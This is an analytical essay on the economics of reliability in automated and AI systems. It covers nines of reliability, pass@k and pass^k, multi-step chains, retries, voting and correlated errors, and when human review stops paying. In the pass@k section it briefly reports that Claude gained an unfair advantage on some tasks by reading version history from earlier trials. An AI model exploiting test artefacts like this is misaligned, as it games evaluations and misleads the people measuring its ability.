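# The strategic and economic value of reliability gains in automated systems

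## Reliability, nines and what counts as a jump in value

The reliability of an automated system is the probability that it does its job correctly. It tends to improve gradually as engineers find and remove faults, and the system's value to its users rises too, though not always at the same pace. If a system's success rate goes from 90 percent to 99.9 percent, its successes per thousand attempts rise from 900 to 999, an increase of 11 percent, while its failures fall from 100 to one. Some users gain only the 11 percent. For others, the hundredfold cut in failures determines whether they can use the system at all, and for people exposed to a weapon or a computer attack, it may determine how much danger they are in. This section examines what separates these cases and when the gain in value or danger comes suddenly.

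Drawing on experience with ordinary software, the AI researcher Leo Gao has argued that a tool that works 90 percent of the time is of little use for automation, because the user spends too much time fixing the failures by hand. Such a tool feels good over a handful of manual runs, and the trouble starts when it is used in an automated sweep. One reply to Gao was that this depends on whether the user can see the failures. A crude web scraper that fetches the right value from nine pages in ten, and flags the tenth, still saves most of the work. Gao answered that the big step in effort is between no manual work and any at all, though they may both be right about different tools.

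### What a reliability figure measures

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the "probability of performing as required" over a time interval, under given conditions. In *RELIABILITY*, Tim Adams of NASA uses a similar definition and counts a statement of reliability as complete only when it gives four things: a probability, an intended function, a period of time and a set of conditions. Much automated work has no natural running time, so a unit of work, such as a shot, a mile, a trade, a step or a whole task, replaces the period of time. Reliability is then the probability that a system completes one stated unit of work correctly under stated conditions, and the failure rate is one minus that probability.

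A reliability figure means nothing without a unit of work. A participant in *George Adams's Shortform*, an online discussion of AI reliability, observes that few people type with better than 99.9 percent accuracy, so human reliability of 99.9 percent holds for about one keystroke, or 0.2 seconds of work. If errors are independent and left uncorrected, the same typist has a 22 percent chance of typing a 1,500-character page without a mistake. Typists can still produce clean pages because they go back and fix their mistakes.

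Capability is what a system can do on a good attempt. Researchers who test AI agents (AI models that act through software tools) use two measures to separate it from reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. The two measures diverge quickly as k grows. Anthropic, an AI company, gives the example of an agent that succeeds three times in four. Over three attempts, it has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 42 percent chance of succeeding every time. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and gives the example of a twenty-sided die, which lands on a chosen face on one roll in twenty but has a pass@100 of 99.4 percent.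 Brooker still accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, an automatic checker reliably picks out the good attempt, and no person has to go through the bad ones.

To estimate either measure, a tester runs a task n times and counts c successes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), the share that contain at least one success. For example, five runs form ten possible pairs. If four runs succeed, six pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that these formulas assume earlier runs do not affect later ones. Anthropic found this assumption violated in its own tests, where its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some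 tasks by reading the version history from previous trials.

If runs of a task are independent, pass^k is the single-run success rate raised to the power k, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that coupling between runs often breaks this rule. The rule also fails when the success rate is an average over tasks with different success rates. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), one agent had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on a group of 48 tasks. It got 15 tasks right in all three runs, 11 in one or two runs, and 22 in none. Most of its failures were on those 22 tasks, and a user who knew which they were could avoid giving them to the agent.

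Definitions of reliability vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the single-run success rate as capability and uses "reliability" only for success on every repeated run. Under the engineers' definition, the single-run success rate on a stated task is itself a reliability, and pass^k is the reliability of a larger unit of work, a batch of k runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy, the average score on a benchmark, cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a formatting error from a deleted file. They define reliability broadly to include consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limits on harm. To calculate value, it is enough to treat reliability more narrowly as the probability of success,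 provided that harm is counted separately as the cost of a failure.

Availability is the share of time that a system is up. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, instead uses the share of requests that succeed, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. Two services with the same availability can differ greatly in reliability. A service that is down for one second every 17 minutes and a service that is down once a year for almost nine hours are both 99.9 percent available. If each runs hour-long jobs that cannot survive an interruption, the first service finishes none of them and the second finishes about 999 in 1,000.

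### Nines and the testing behind them

Engineers count high reliability in nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. In Google's example, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of four nines can fail up to 250 of them and still meet it.

Each additional nine also takes about ten times as many failure-free trials to prove. If a system's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × f ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its probability is 3/n. Conversely, showing with 95 percent confidence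 that a failure rate is no higher than f takes about 3/f trials without a failure.

| Reliability | Nines | Failures per 10,000 units | Failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 29 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 29,956 |

Demonstrating three nines therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. At one trial an hour, 3,000 trials take 125 days of round-the-clock testing.

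When the unit of work is small and failures are rare, demonstrating reliability takes a very large number of trials. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites one of RAND's figures, 275 million failure-free miles to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95 percent confidence. This figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by that rate is 275 million.

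The trials also have to differ from one another in the way that real jobs do. *George Adams's Shortform* includes a discussion of how anyone could show that a model is 99.9 percent reliable on one-minute tasks without 1,000 different tasks of that length. The nearest substitute would be to run about 40 tasks 25 times each, and the model would probably pass every run because none of the 40 happens to be one it fails. The 1,000 runs would show how consistently the model performs those tasks, but they would count as only 40 trials of one-minute tasks in general. Passing all 40 would rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent.

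### Four shapes

A value function gives a system's worth to its user at each level of reliability. People use "threshold" loosely when describing four different shapes of this function. On a straight line, every added percentage point of reliability is worth the same, and the only threshold is where the line crosses zero. At a kink, the slope changes abruptly but the function remains continuous. In a steep rise, the value climbs continuously, but mostly within a narrow range of reliability. A jump is a discontinuity, where an arbitrarily small gain in reliability changes the value by a finite amount.

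In real cases, an apparent jump in value is often a steep rise. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), an essay on whether advanced AI will arrive in a sudden leap, gives the example of boats, which may improve continuously but still have to pass a threshold before they can reach the next island. If a boat has a fixed range and the sea is calm, passing that threshold is a jump. When weather, currents and cargo vary, the chance of arriving rises over a series of improved designs.

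Gao's step between no manual work and any manual work has the same form. Suppose that a batch of 1,000 overnight jobs is worth 1 if no job needs manual work and nothing otherwise, and that the jobs fail independently. At 99 percent reliability per job, the whole batch runs without manual work 0.004 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent reliability, this rises to 37 percent of the time, and at 99.99 percent, to 90 percent. Almost all the value comes from the last percentage point of reliability. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps that must all go right.

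*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses nuclear fission to argue that smooth progress can have abrupt results. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and keeps growing if it produces slightly more. After 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.99 leaves 0.004 percent of the original neutrons, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies them by 21,000. The number after any fixed count of generations still varies continuously with the factor, so the rise is steep but becomes a jump only if the reaction can run forever. It is steep because of feedback, as each generation produces the next. A tool that merely becomes more reliable has no such loop unless people use it to build its successor.

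### When a failure costs fifty successes

In the simplest value function, each success is worth 1 and each failure is worth 0, so the value of one unit of work is p, the reliability. Raising reliability from 90 to 99.9 percent increases this value from 0.9 to 0.999, or by 11 percent. Google's handbook gives a commercial example of a service with $1 million in revenue, in which each request has equal value. Improving its reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent brings in $900, so the improvement is not worth making if it costs more than that.

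Now suppose each failure costs 50. The value of one unit of work at reliability p is then p − 50(1 − p), or 51p − 50. That is −4.1 at 90 percent, 0.49 at 99 percent and 0.95 at 99.9 percent. Value rises in a straight line with reliability, but the system goes from harmful to useful at the break-even point of 50/51, or 98.04 percent. The gain from 90 percent to a higher reliability can't be meaningfully expressed as a multiple, because the starting value is negative.

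Most of the improvement comes from moving from 90 to 99 percent, which adds 4.59 per unit of work. Moving on to 99.9 percent adds 0.46, and a fourth nine adds 0.05. Extra nines soon stop mattering for this job, but they can make the system worth using for others. If one failure cancels the value of L successes, the break-even reliability is L/(1 + L). A 90 percent system is therefore worth using only where a failure cancels fewer than 9 successes, a 99 percent system fewer than 99, and a 99.9 percent system fewer than 999. Each nine opens up work with stakes about ten times higher, so its value depends on how much such work there is, which can't be determined from reliability figures.

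The cost of a failure also settles the disagreement over Gao's remark. When the scraper misses a page and flags it, the user copies the value by hand, as they would have done without the scraper. Almost nothing is lost, so 90 percent reliability delivers nearly 90 percent of the possible value. An undetected error that spoils all the work depending on it may cancel the value of 50 successes or more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that the cost per success must include failed attempts, recovery and review. Brooker's *It's time to be right* (2026) sorts uses of AI agents by how often defects occur and how serious they are. Tools with frequent but trivial defects still have a large market in throwaway scripts and email summaries, while rare but serious defects restrict a tool to experts who can find and repair them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent which succeeds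 on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and yet unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Why a free user meets kinks and no jumps

A user can leave the tool idle, for a value of zero, rather than run it at a loss of 4.1 per job. This option puts a kink in the straight line at 98.04 percent reliability. Value is zero up to that point and rises with a slope of 51 above it.

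Suppose there is also low-stakes work, in which a success gains 0.2 and a failure loses 0.2. Its value is 0.4p − 0.2, or 0.16 at 90 percent reliability. The best policy is now to leave the tool idle below 50 percent reliability, give it the low-stakes work between 50 and 98.42 percent, and give it the high-stakes work above that. Both kinds of work are worth about 0.19 at 98.42 percent.

Each use's value is a straight line in reliability, and at each level of reliability the user picks the highest line. One line overtakes another where they cross, and the two uses are equally valuable there, so switching between them brings no sudden gain. Adding more options can create more kinks, where the slope changes, but no jumps in value. If no line has a slope above 51, an extra hundredth of a percentage point of reliability adds at most 0.0051 to the user's value, whatever the starting level.

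However, just above 98.42 percent reliability, the user shifts all the work from low-stakes to high-stakes tasks, even though their own gain hardly changes. The number of high-stakes deployments jumps, and the harm to other people can jump with it. For example, an attacker at the break-even point gains almost nothing by attacking instead of waiting, but the victim may lose everything. Across a population of users, the shift is more gradual because their costs differ and they switch at different points.

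Permission rules can make a system's value to its user jump at a reliability threshold. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Suppose a regulator bars the use of the system in the example if its reliability is below 99.9 percent. Its value to the user is then zero at 99.89 percent and 0.95 at 99.9 percent. In practice, the threshold is less sharp because regulators see test results and not true reliability. If the rule requires 3,000 trials without a failure, a system whose true reliability is exactly 99.9 percent passes only 5 percent of the time. It needs a reliability of about 99.98 percent for an even chance of passing and 99.998 percent for a 95 percent chance. The developer therefore faces a steep rise in value instead of a jump, and the rise occurs well above the 99.9 percent that the rule was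 meant to secure.

Contests with a single winner can have the same effect. If a customer always buys from the more reliable of two suppliers, a supplier with even the smallest lead gets the whole order. AI Impacts considers a similar argument, that the value machines generate jumps when they go from slightly worse than people to slightly better. It finds the argument weak because people differ widely in skill and the gap between person and machine varies from task to task. It sees a threshold mainly where an employer has to hire either a person or a machine. Luck also makes the jump less sharp, since a side with slightly better weapons wins only slightly more often.

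All-or-nothing investments are a less clear-cut case. A firm that must build a whole plant or none will build once the expected profit covers the cost. Its net gain at that point is zero, so the value to the firm has a kink there rather than a jump. But output jumps from zero to a full plant's worth, so customers, workers, rivals and, if the product is a weapon, its targets experience a sudden gain or loss.

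### The same curve on another axis

How steep a rise in value looks depends on the chart's horizontal axis. Plotted against the failure rate f, the example is again a straight line, 1 − 51f. Plotted against the number of nines, it is a curve that rises sharply from −4.1 at one nine to 0.49 at two, crossing zero at about 1.7 nines, and then flattens out, with 0.95 at three nines and 0.995 at four. The batch of 1,000 jobs changes in the opposite way. Its value rises very steeply near 100% when reliability is plotted in percentage points, but on a scale of nines the same rise is spread over two tenfold cuts in the failure rate, each of which may take a lot of engineering. According to Google's handbook, one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before.

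How suddenly a system becomes valuable depends on how quickly its failure rate falls. Suppose that the failure rate in the example starts at 10 percent and halves every year. The system breaks even after about 2.4 years, reaches 99 percent reliability after 3.3 and reaches 99.9 percent after 6.6, so its owner would have plenty of warning. If a single new release cut the failure rate a hundredfold, the system would go from harmful to useful in a day, with the value function unchanged. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of progress at the past rate that one advance is worth. By that measure, a leap in computer chess in 2007 was worth a little over five years. Leaps of more than about ten years appear to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified around five of them.

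The essay also gives a reason to expect value to change more smoothly than technical performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would foresee this and invest in reaching that speed until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts presents this as a largely untested theory. It cites nuclear weapons as partial support, since their explosive power per unit of weight jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. The argument also assumes that someone is aiming for the threshold. When reliability rises as a by-product of general improvement, as it may when a developer releases a better general-purpose AI model, a user can cross a break-even point that nobody had invested in reaching.

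### The threshold argument

The argument for expecting a sudden jump in value or danger from a gain in reliability depends on three premises all being true.

1. Value depends on long chains of steps or on costly failures.
2. Reliability crosses the critical range quickly.
3. Nothing else limits use.

If units of work are independent and failures do little damage, value is proportional to reliability, and moving from 90 to 99.9 percent adds about 11 percent, however quickly the improvement comes. If failures do serious damage but each additional nine takes years to achieve, value rises steeply with reliability but gradually over time, so users, rivals and regulators have time to adjust.

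The value of an extra nine also depends on the reliability of everything else between the system and its user. Google's engineers note that a person with a 99 percent reliable smartphone cannot tell a 99.99 percent reliable service from a 99.999 percent reliable one. If phone and service fail independently, the extra nine raises the share of requests that get through from 98.990 to 98.999 percent. Google measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01 and 1 percent, and users may not notice further improvements to a service whose own error rate is already below that level.

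## Chains of steps, second attempts and shared causes of failure

A chain is a task of several steps that fails if any step fails and goes unrepaired. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability p^n, as with n repeated runs of one task. Economists study this structure under the name O-ring production, and it also applies to an attack that has to destroy every target.

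| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from solving p^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), or roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate. Each extra nine therefore allows a system to complete about ten times as many steps in a row with a 50 percent chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and apply it to language models. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent looks small on a test of single steps, and they argue that such tests understate progress if a model's economic value comes from the length of the tasks it can finish.

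### How wide the rise is

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p and has a small failure rate f, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n, which is close to e^(−nf). The chain succeeds 10 percent of the time when nf is 2.30 and 90 percent of the time when nf is 0.105. Moving from 10 to 90 percent therefore requires cutting the failure rate of each step about 22-fold, or 1.3 nines, whatever the length of the chain. For a 50-step chain, this means raising the reliability of each step from 95.5 to 99.8 percent, and for a 1,000-step chain, from 99.77 to 99.99 percent. The second range is much narrower in percentage points, but if engineers halve the failure rate every year, both improvements take about four and a half years.

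Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99.9 percent takes a chain's success rate from below 10 percent to above 90 percent only if the chain has roughly 22 to 105 steps. Shorter chains already succeed more than 10 percent of the time with 90 percent reliable steps, and longer ones still fail more than 10 percent of the time with 99.9 percent reliable steps. The gain in percentage points peaks at about 45 steps, so the 50-step chain in the table is close to the most favourable case. A five-step chain gains 40 points, and a 2,000-step chain goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding 14 percent of the time.

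Most users have jobs of many lengths, which smooths the curve. Suppose a user's jobs are split equally among chains of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. At 90 percent reliability per step, the system finishes 25 percent of the jobs. At two nines it finishes 45 percent, at three nines 65 percent and at four nines 85 percent. Each additional nine adds about 20 percentage points. A user sees a steep rise only if most of the value comes from jobs of similar length, or if the long jobs are worth far more than the short ones.

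### Steps that get harder as the task goes on

The formula assumes that p stays the same from the first step to the last. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being right. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50 percent.

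Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the model had to read. To test whether the model's own mistakes also contributed, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models performed well with a long, correct record, but they too did worse when it contained errors. The hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far, therefore need not be constant, and one error can make others more likely.

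Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, managed 432. If every addition carries the same risk of error, these figures imply reliabilities of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent per addition, a difference that a test of single additions would hardly have shown.

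### Second attempts

The probability that a chain of steps succeeds is the product of the steps' success probabilities. For repeated attempts at one task, multiplying the failure probabilities gives the chance that every attempt fails. If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten attempts at 50 percent each give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success, and so do three attempts at 90 percent each.

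The 90 percent system seldom needs all three attempts. It makes a second attempt one time in ten and a third one time in a hundred, for an average of 1.11 attempts per job. A system that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time on its first attempt needs about a tenth fewer attempts. Where attempts are cheap, failures do no harm and anyone can recognise a success, the two extra nines are worth only that saving, even to a user who insists on 99.9 percent.

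Those conditions often fail. Nobody can retry a car crash, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may get no second chance. Recognising a success can also be as hard as producing one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for an imperfect checker, in which the chance of ending up with a correct answer equals the chance that the checker accepts any answer times the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten. If a system is right half the time, 50 percent of its attempts are correct and accepted, and 5 percent are wrong and accepted. The final answer is therefore right at most 91 percent of the time, however many attempts the user allows. With the same checker, a system that is right 90 percent of the time can reach at most 98.9 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, it needs a checker that accepts fewer than one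 wrong answer in a hundred.

With only a few attempts, the result is close to what a perfect checker would give, but the ceiling matters when there are many. The checker's errors do the most harm on hard tasks. If the system is right once in a hundred attempts, the same checker accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical problems. When human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic check, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

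### Checking each step

The amount of work a chain takes depends heavily on where the user checks it. The 50-step chain at 90 percent per step succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. If a user can check only the finished result, getting one success takes 194 complete runs on average, or 9,700 steps. If the user can check each step perfectly and repeat the ones that fail, the job takes 56 steps on average. A check that catches and repairs only nine failures in ten still cuts the effective failure rate per step from 10 to 1 percent, which adds one nine of reliability.

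Voting can replace a checker when the right answer is the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

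The researchers split the job into single moves and gave each one to fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy saw the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without an error.

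If each vote on a step gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 0.9, a lead of three gives 99.86 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps, a lead of eight is enough at 90 percent reliability per vote, which takes about ten votes a step, and a lead of three is enough at 99.9 percent, which takes about three. Either way, the chain would succeed more than 97 percent of the time, whereas without voting it would practically always fail. So with independent errors and a vote on every step, the job is feasible at either reliability, and the gain from 90 to 99.9 percent mainly cuts the number of votes by about two-thirds.

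This result may not generalise, for several reasons. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and the steps were nearly alike. An ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle, though they chose it to test execution. The cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each copy handles at once, because copies seldom produce exactly the same long sequence of moves. The researchers leave open which important tasks are hard to divide into such small steps. In a preliminary trial, their system divided multiplication problems into steps itself, and solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones.

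Voting also fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one, because extra votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. Even in the puzzle, errors clustered on certain moves, one of which took 18 votes to settle. When the researchers kept the overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

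Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a majority vote among many answers from one model, Gemma 3 12B, improved results only marginally. The answers may have shared the same mistakes because each was based on the same record of earlier turns, including its errors, while every copy in the puzzle started from a short description of the current position. Shortening the record to the last few turns did help the models. Asking them to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

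### Shared causes of failure

A shared cause of failure is a fault that makes several attempts or copies fail together. Suppose a system is 90 percent reliable and one failure in ten comes from a cause that defeats every attempt at the same job. Then 1 percent of jobs will fail however many times they are tried. Three attempts give 98.9 percent reliability, instead of the 99.9 percent they would give if failures were independent, and no number of attempts gives more than 99 percent.

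Shared causes of failure make a chain of steps more likely to succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. If each of fifty steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 60.5 percent of the time. If all the failures fall in the same 1 percent of runs, the chain succeeds 99 percent of the time. Retries and voting, however, work better when failures don't occur together.

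The classic test of whether failures are independent comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side and the majority decides. Knight and Leveson reported the test in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

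Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Several students had made the same subtle mistakes, such as comparing the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, or overlooking one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. They had not copied from one another or misread an ambiguous instruction. People working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

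Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that voting might deliver less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that at the extreme reliabilities life-critical software needs, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently.

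Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against an expected 115. Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry, in which a program computes the circle through three points when it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this error, and it appeared in all three languages.

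Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times, a threefold improvement, or about half a nine. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting worked well against a single bad program, such as one that failed 10,469 times, but the worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs had the same fault.

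*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger study, in which 12 language models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 percent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

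*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are ones a second model would also make, so a vote among models can add fewer nines of reliability than their individual scores would lead one to expect.

Any scheme for choosing among several models' answers is limited by how often all of them are wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, so no vote or choice among their answers could have exceeded 94.8 percent accuracy. The estimate rests on only 17 such problems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. A smaller experiment found that all models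 failed on 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options. Chen also proves that the usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, cannot determine this ceiling, because two groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model fails.

### A third, a third and a third

The most common shared cause of failure may be that the task is too hard for the system. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports that GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This means that it would complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. Its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length, rather than being about even on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,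 failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The retry formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives it as the average across tasks of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, where p(x) is the chance of success on task x. Suppose the three groups have success rates of 100, 50 and 0 percent, and the user has a perfect checker.

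| Attempts allowed | If every task is a coin toss | With METR's three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66.6% |

Retries add at most 17 percentage points to the chance of success, and most of that gain comes from the second and third attempts. A user who needs ten successes in a row on the same task has a 33 percent chance of getting them, compared with 0.1 percent if each attempt were an independent coin toss.

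*ComBench* (2026) shows a similar split on olympiad problems that ask for a mathematical construction. GPT-5.5 solved 68 percent of them at least once in four tries and 42 percent on all four. If every problem had been equally hard, a model that solved 68 percent at least once would have solved only about 0.4 percent all four times.

The true ceiling may be higher than two thirds, because METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 10 percent chance of success fails six times in a row more than half the time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) found that another 128 attempts solved about 19 percent of the problems that a model had failed to solve in its first 128. If GPT-5's true success rate were 5 percent on the third of tasks that it always failed, ten attempts with a perfect checker would raise its overall success rate to 80 percent, and a hundred would raise it above 99 percent.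 But false passes do the most damage on these tasks, because a checker that accepted one in twenty wrong answers would accept about as many wrong answers as right ones.

The split also affects what a better model is worth. Suppose a new release always completes the mixed third of tasks, raising average reliability from 50 to 67 percent. A user without a checker gains 17 percentage points. A user with a good checker and cheap retries was already completing nearly all of those tasks, and saves only some attempts. If the release instead succeeds half the time on the third that used to fail every time, average reliability rises by the same 17 points, but the user with the checker can now complete nearly all tasks.

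## When human checking stops paying for itself

Retries help only if failures are recognised, and in many workplaces a person does this by reading the machine's output before anyone acts on it. As the machine improves, this reviewer finds fewer failures for the same pay. Once the machine is reliable enough, the review costs more than the failures it prevents, and a user who drops it takes Gao's step from some manual work to none. This step may bring the largest economic change, even though the user's own costs barely change at that point.

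### One job done three ways

Suppose a person does a job for $20 and never makes a mistake. A machine does it for $1. For another $5, a reviewer checks the machine's output, catches 80 percent of its failures and repairs them at no extra charge. Every uncaught failure costs the firm $1,000. If the machine's failure rate is f, a job costs on average 6 + 200f dollars with review and 1 + 1,000f dollars without it.

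| Reliability | Cost with review | Cost without review | Cheapest choice | Uncaught failures per 10,000 jobs under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $26.00 | $101.00 | The person, at $20 | 0 |
| 99% | $8.00 | $11.00 | Machine with review | 20 |
| 99.9% | $6.20 | $2.00 | Machine alone | 10 |

Above 93 percent reliability, the machine with human review costs less than a person doing the job. Review stops paying for itself above 99.375 percent, where a job costs $7.25 with or without it. Between these two levels, each extra percentage point of reliability saves $2 a job. Above 99.375 percent, further gains save money at a rate of $10 a point, because no one is checking for failures.

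Reviewers check every job at 99.37 percent reliability and none at 99.38 percent, while the firm's cost per job falls by about six cents. Uncaught failures jump from 12.5 to 62.5 per 10,000 jobs and don't return to 12.5 until reliability reaches 99.875 percent. In this example the firm pays for all the failures, so the saved wages cover the extra losses. If customers bore half of each loss, the firm would drop review earlier, at 98.75 percent, and customers' losses would then rise from $1.25 to $6.25 per job.

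Dropping review saves less in wages than replacing the person does. If the $20 and the $5 are both pay at the same hourly rate, replacing the person at 93 percent removes three quarters of the human time in each job, and dropping review removes the last quarter. Most of the total saving also comes before review ends, as cost falls from $20 to $7.25. After that, it can fall no lower than $1.

Ending review has a larger effect on how much work the firm can do. Someone who could do two jobs an hour can review eight, so a firm with 100 staff can complete at most 800 reviewed jobs an hour. Without review, its output depends on how many machines it can run and how many jobs it can sell. Similarly, a taxi company that removes the safety drivers from its self-driving cars is no longer limited by how many drivers it has. The size of the change depends on how scarce reviewers were and how much demand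 was unmet.

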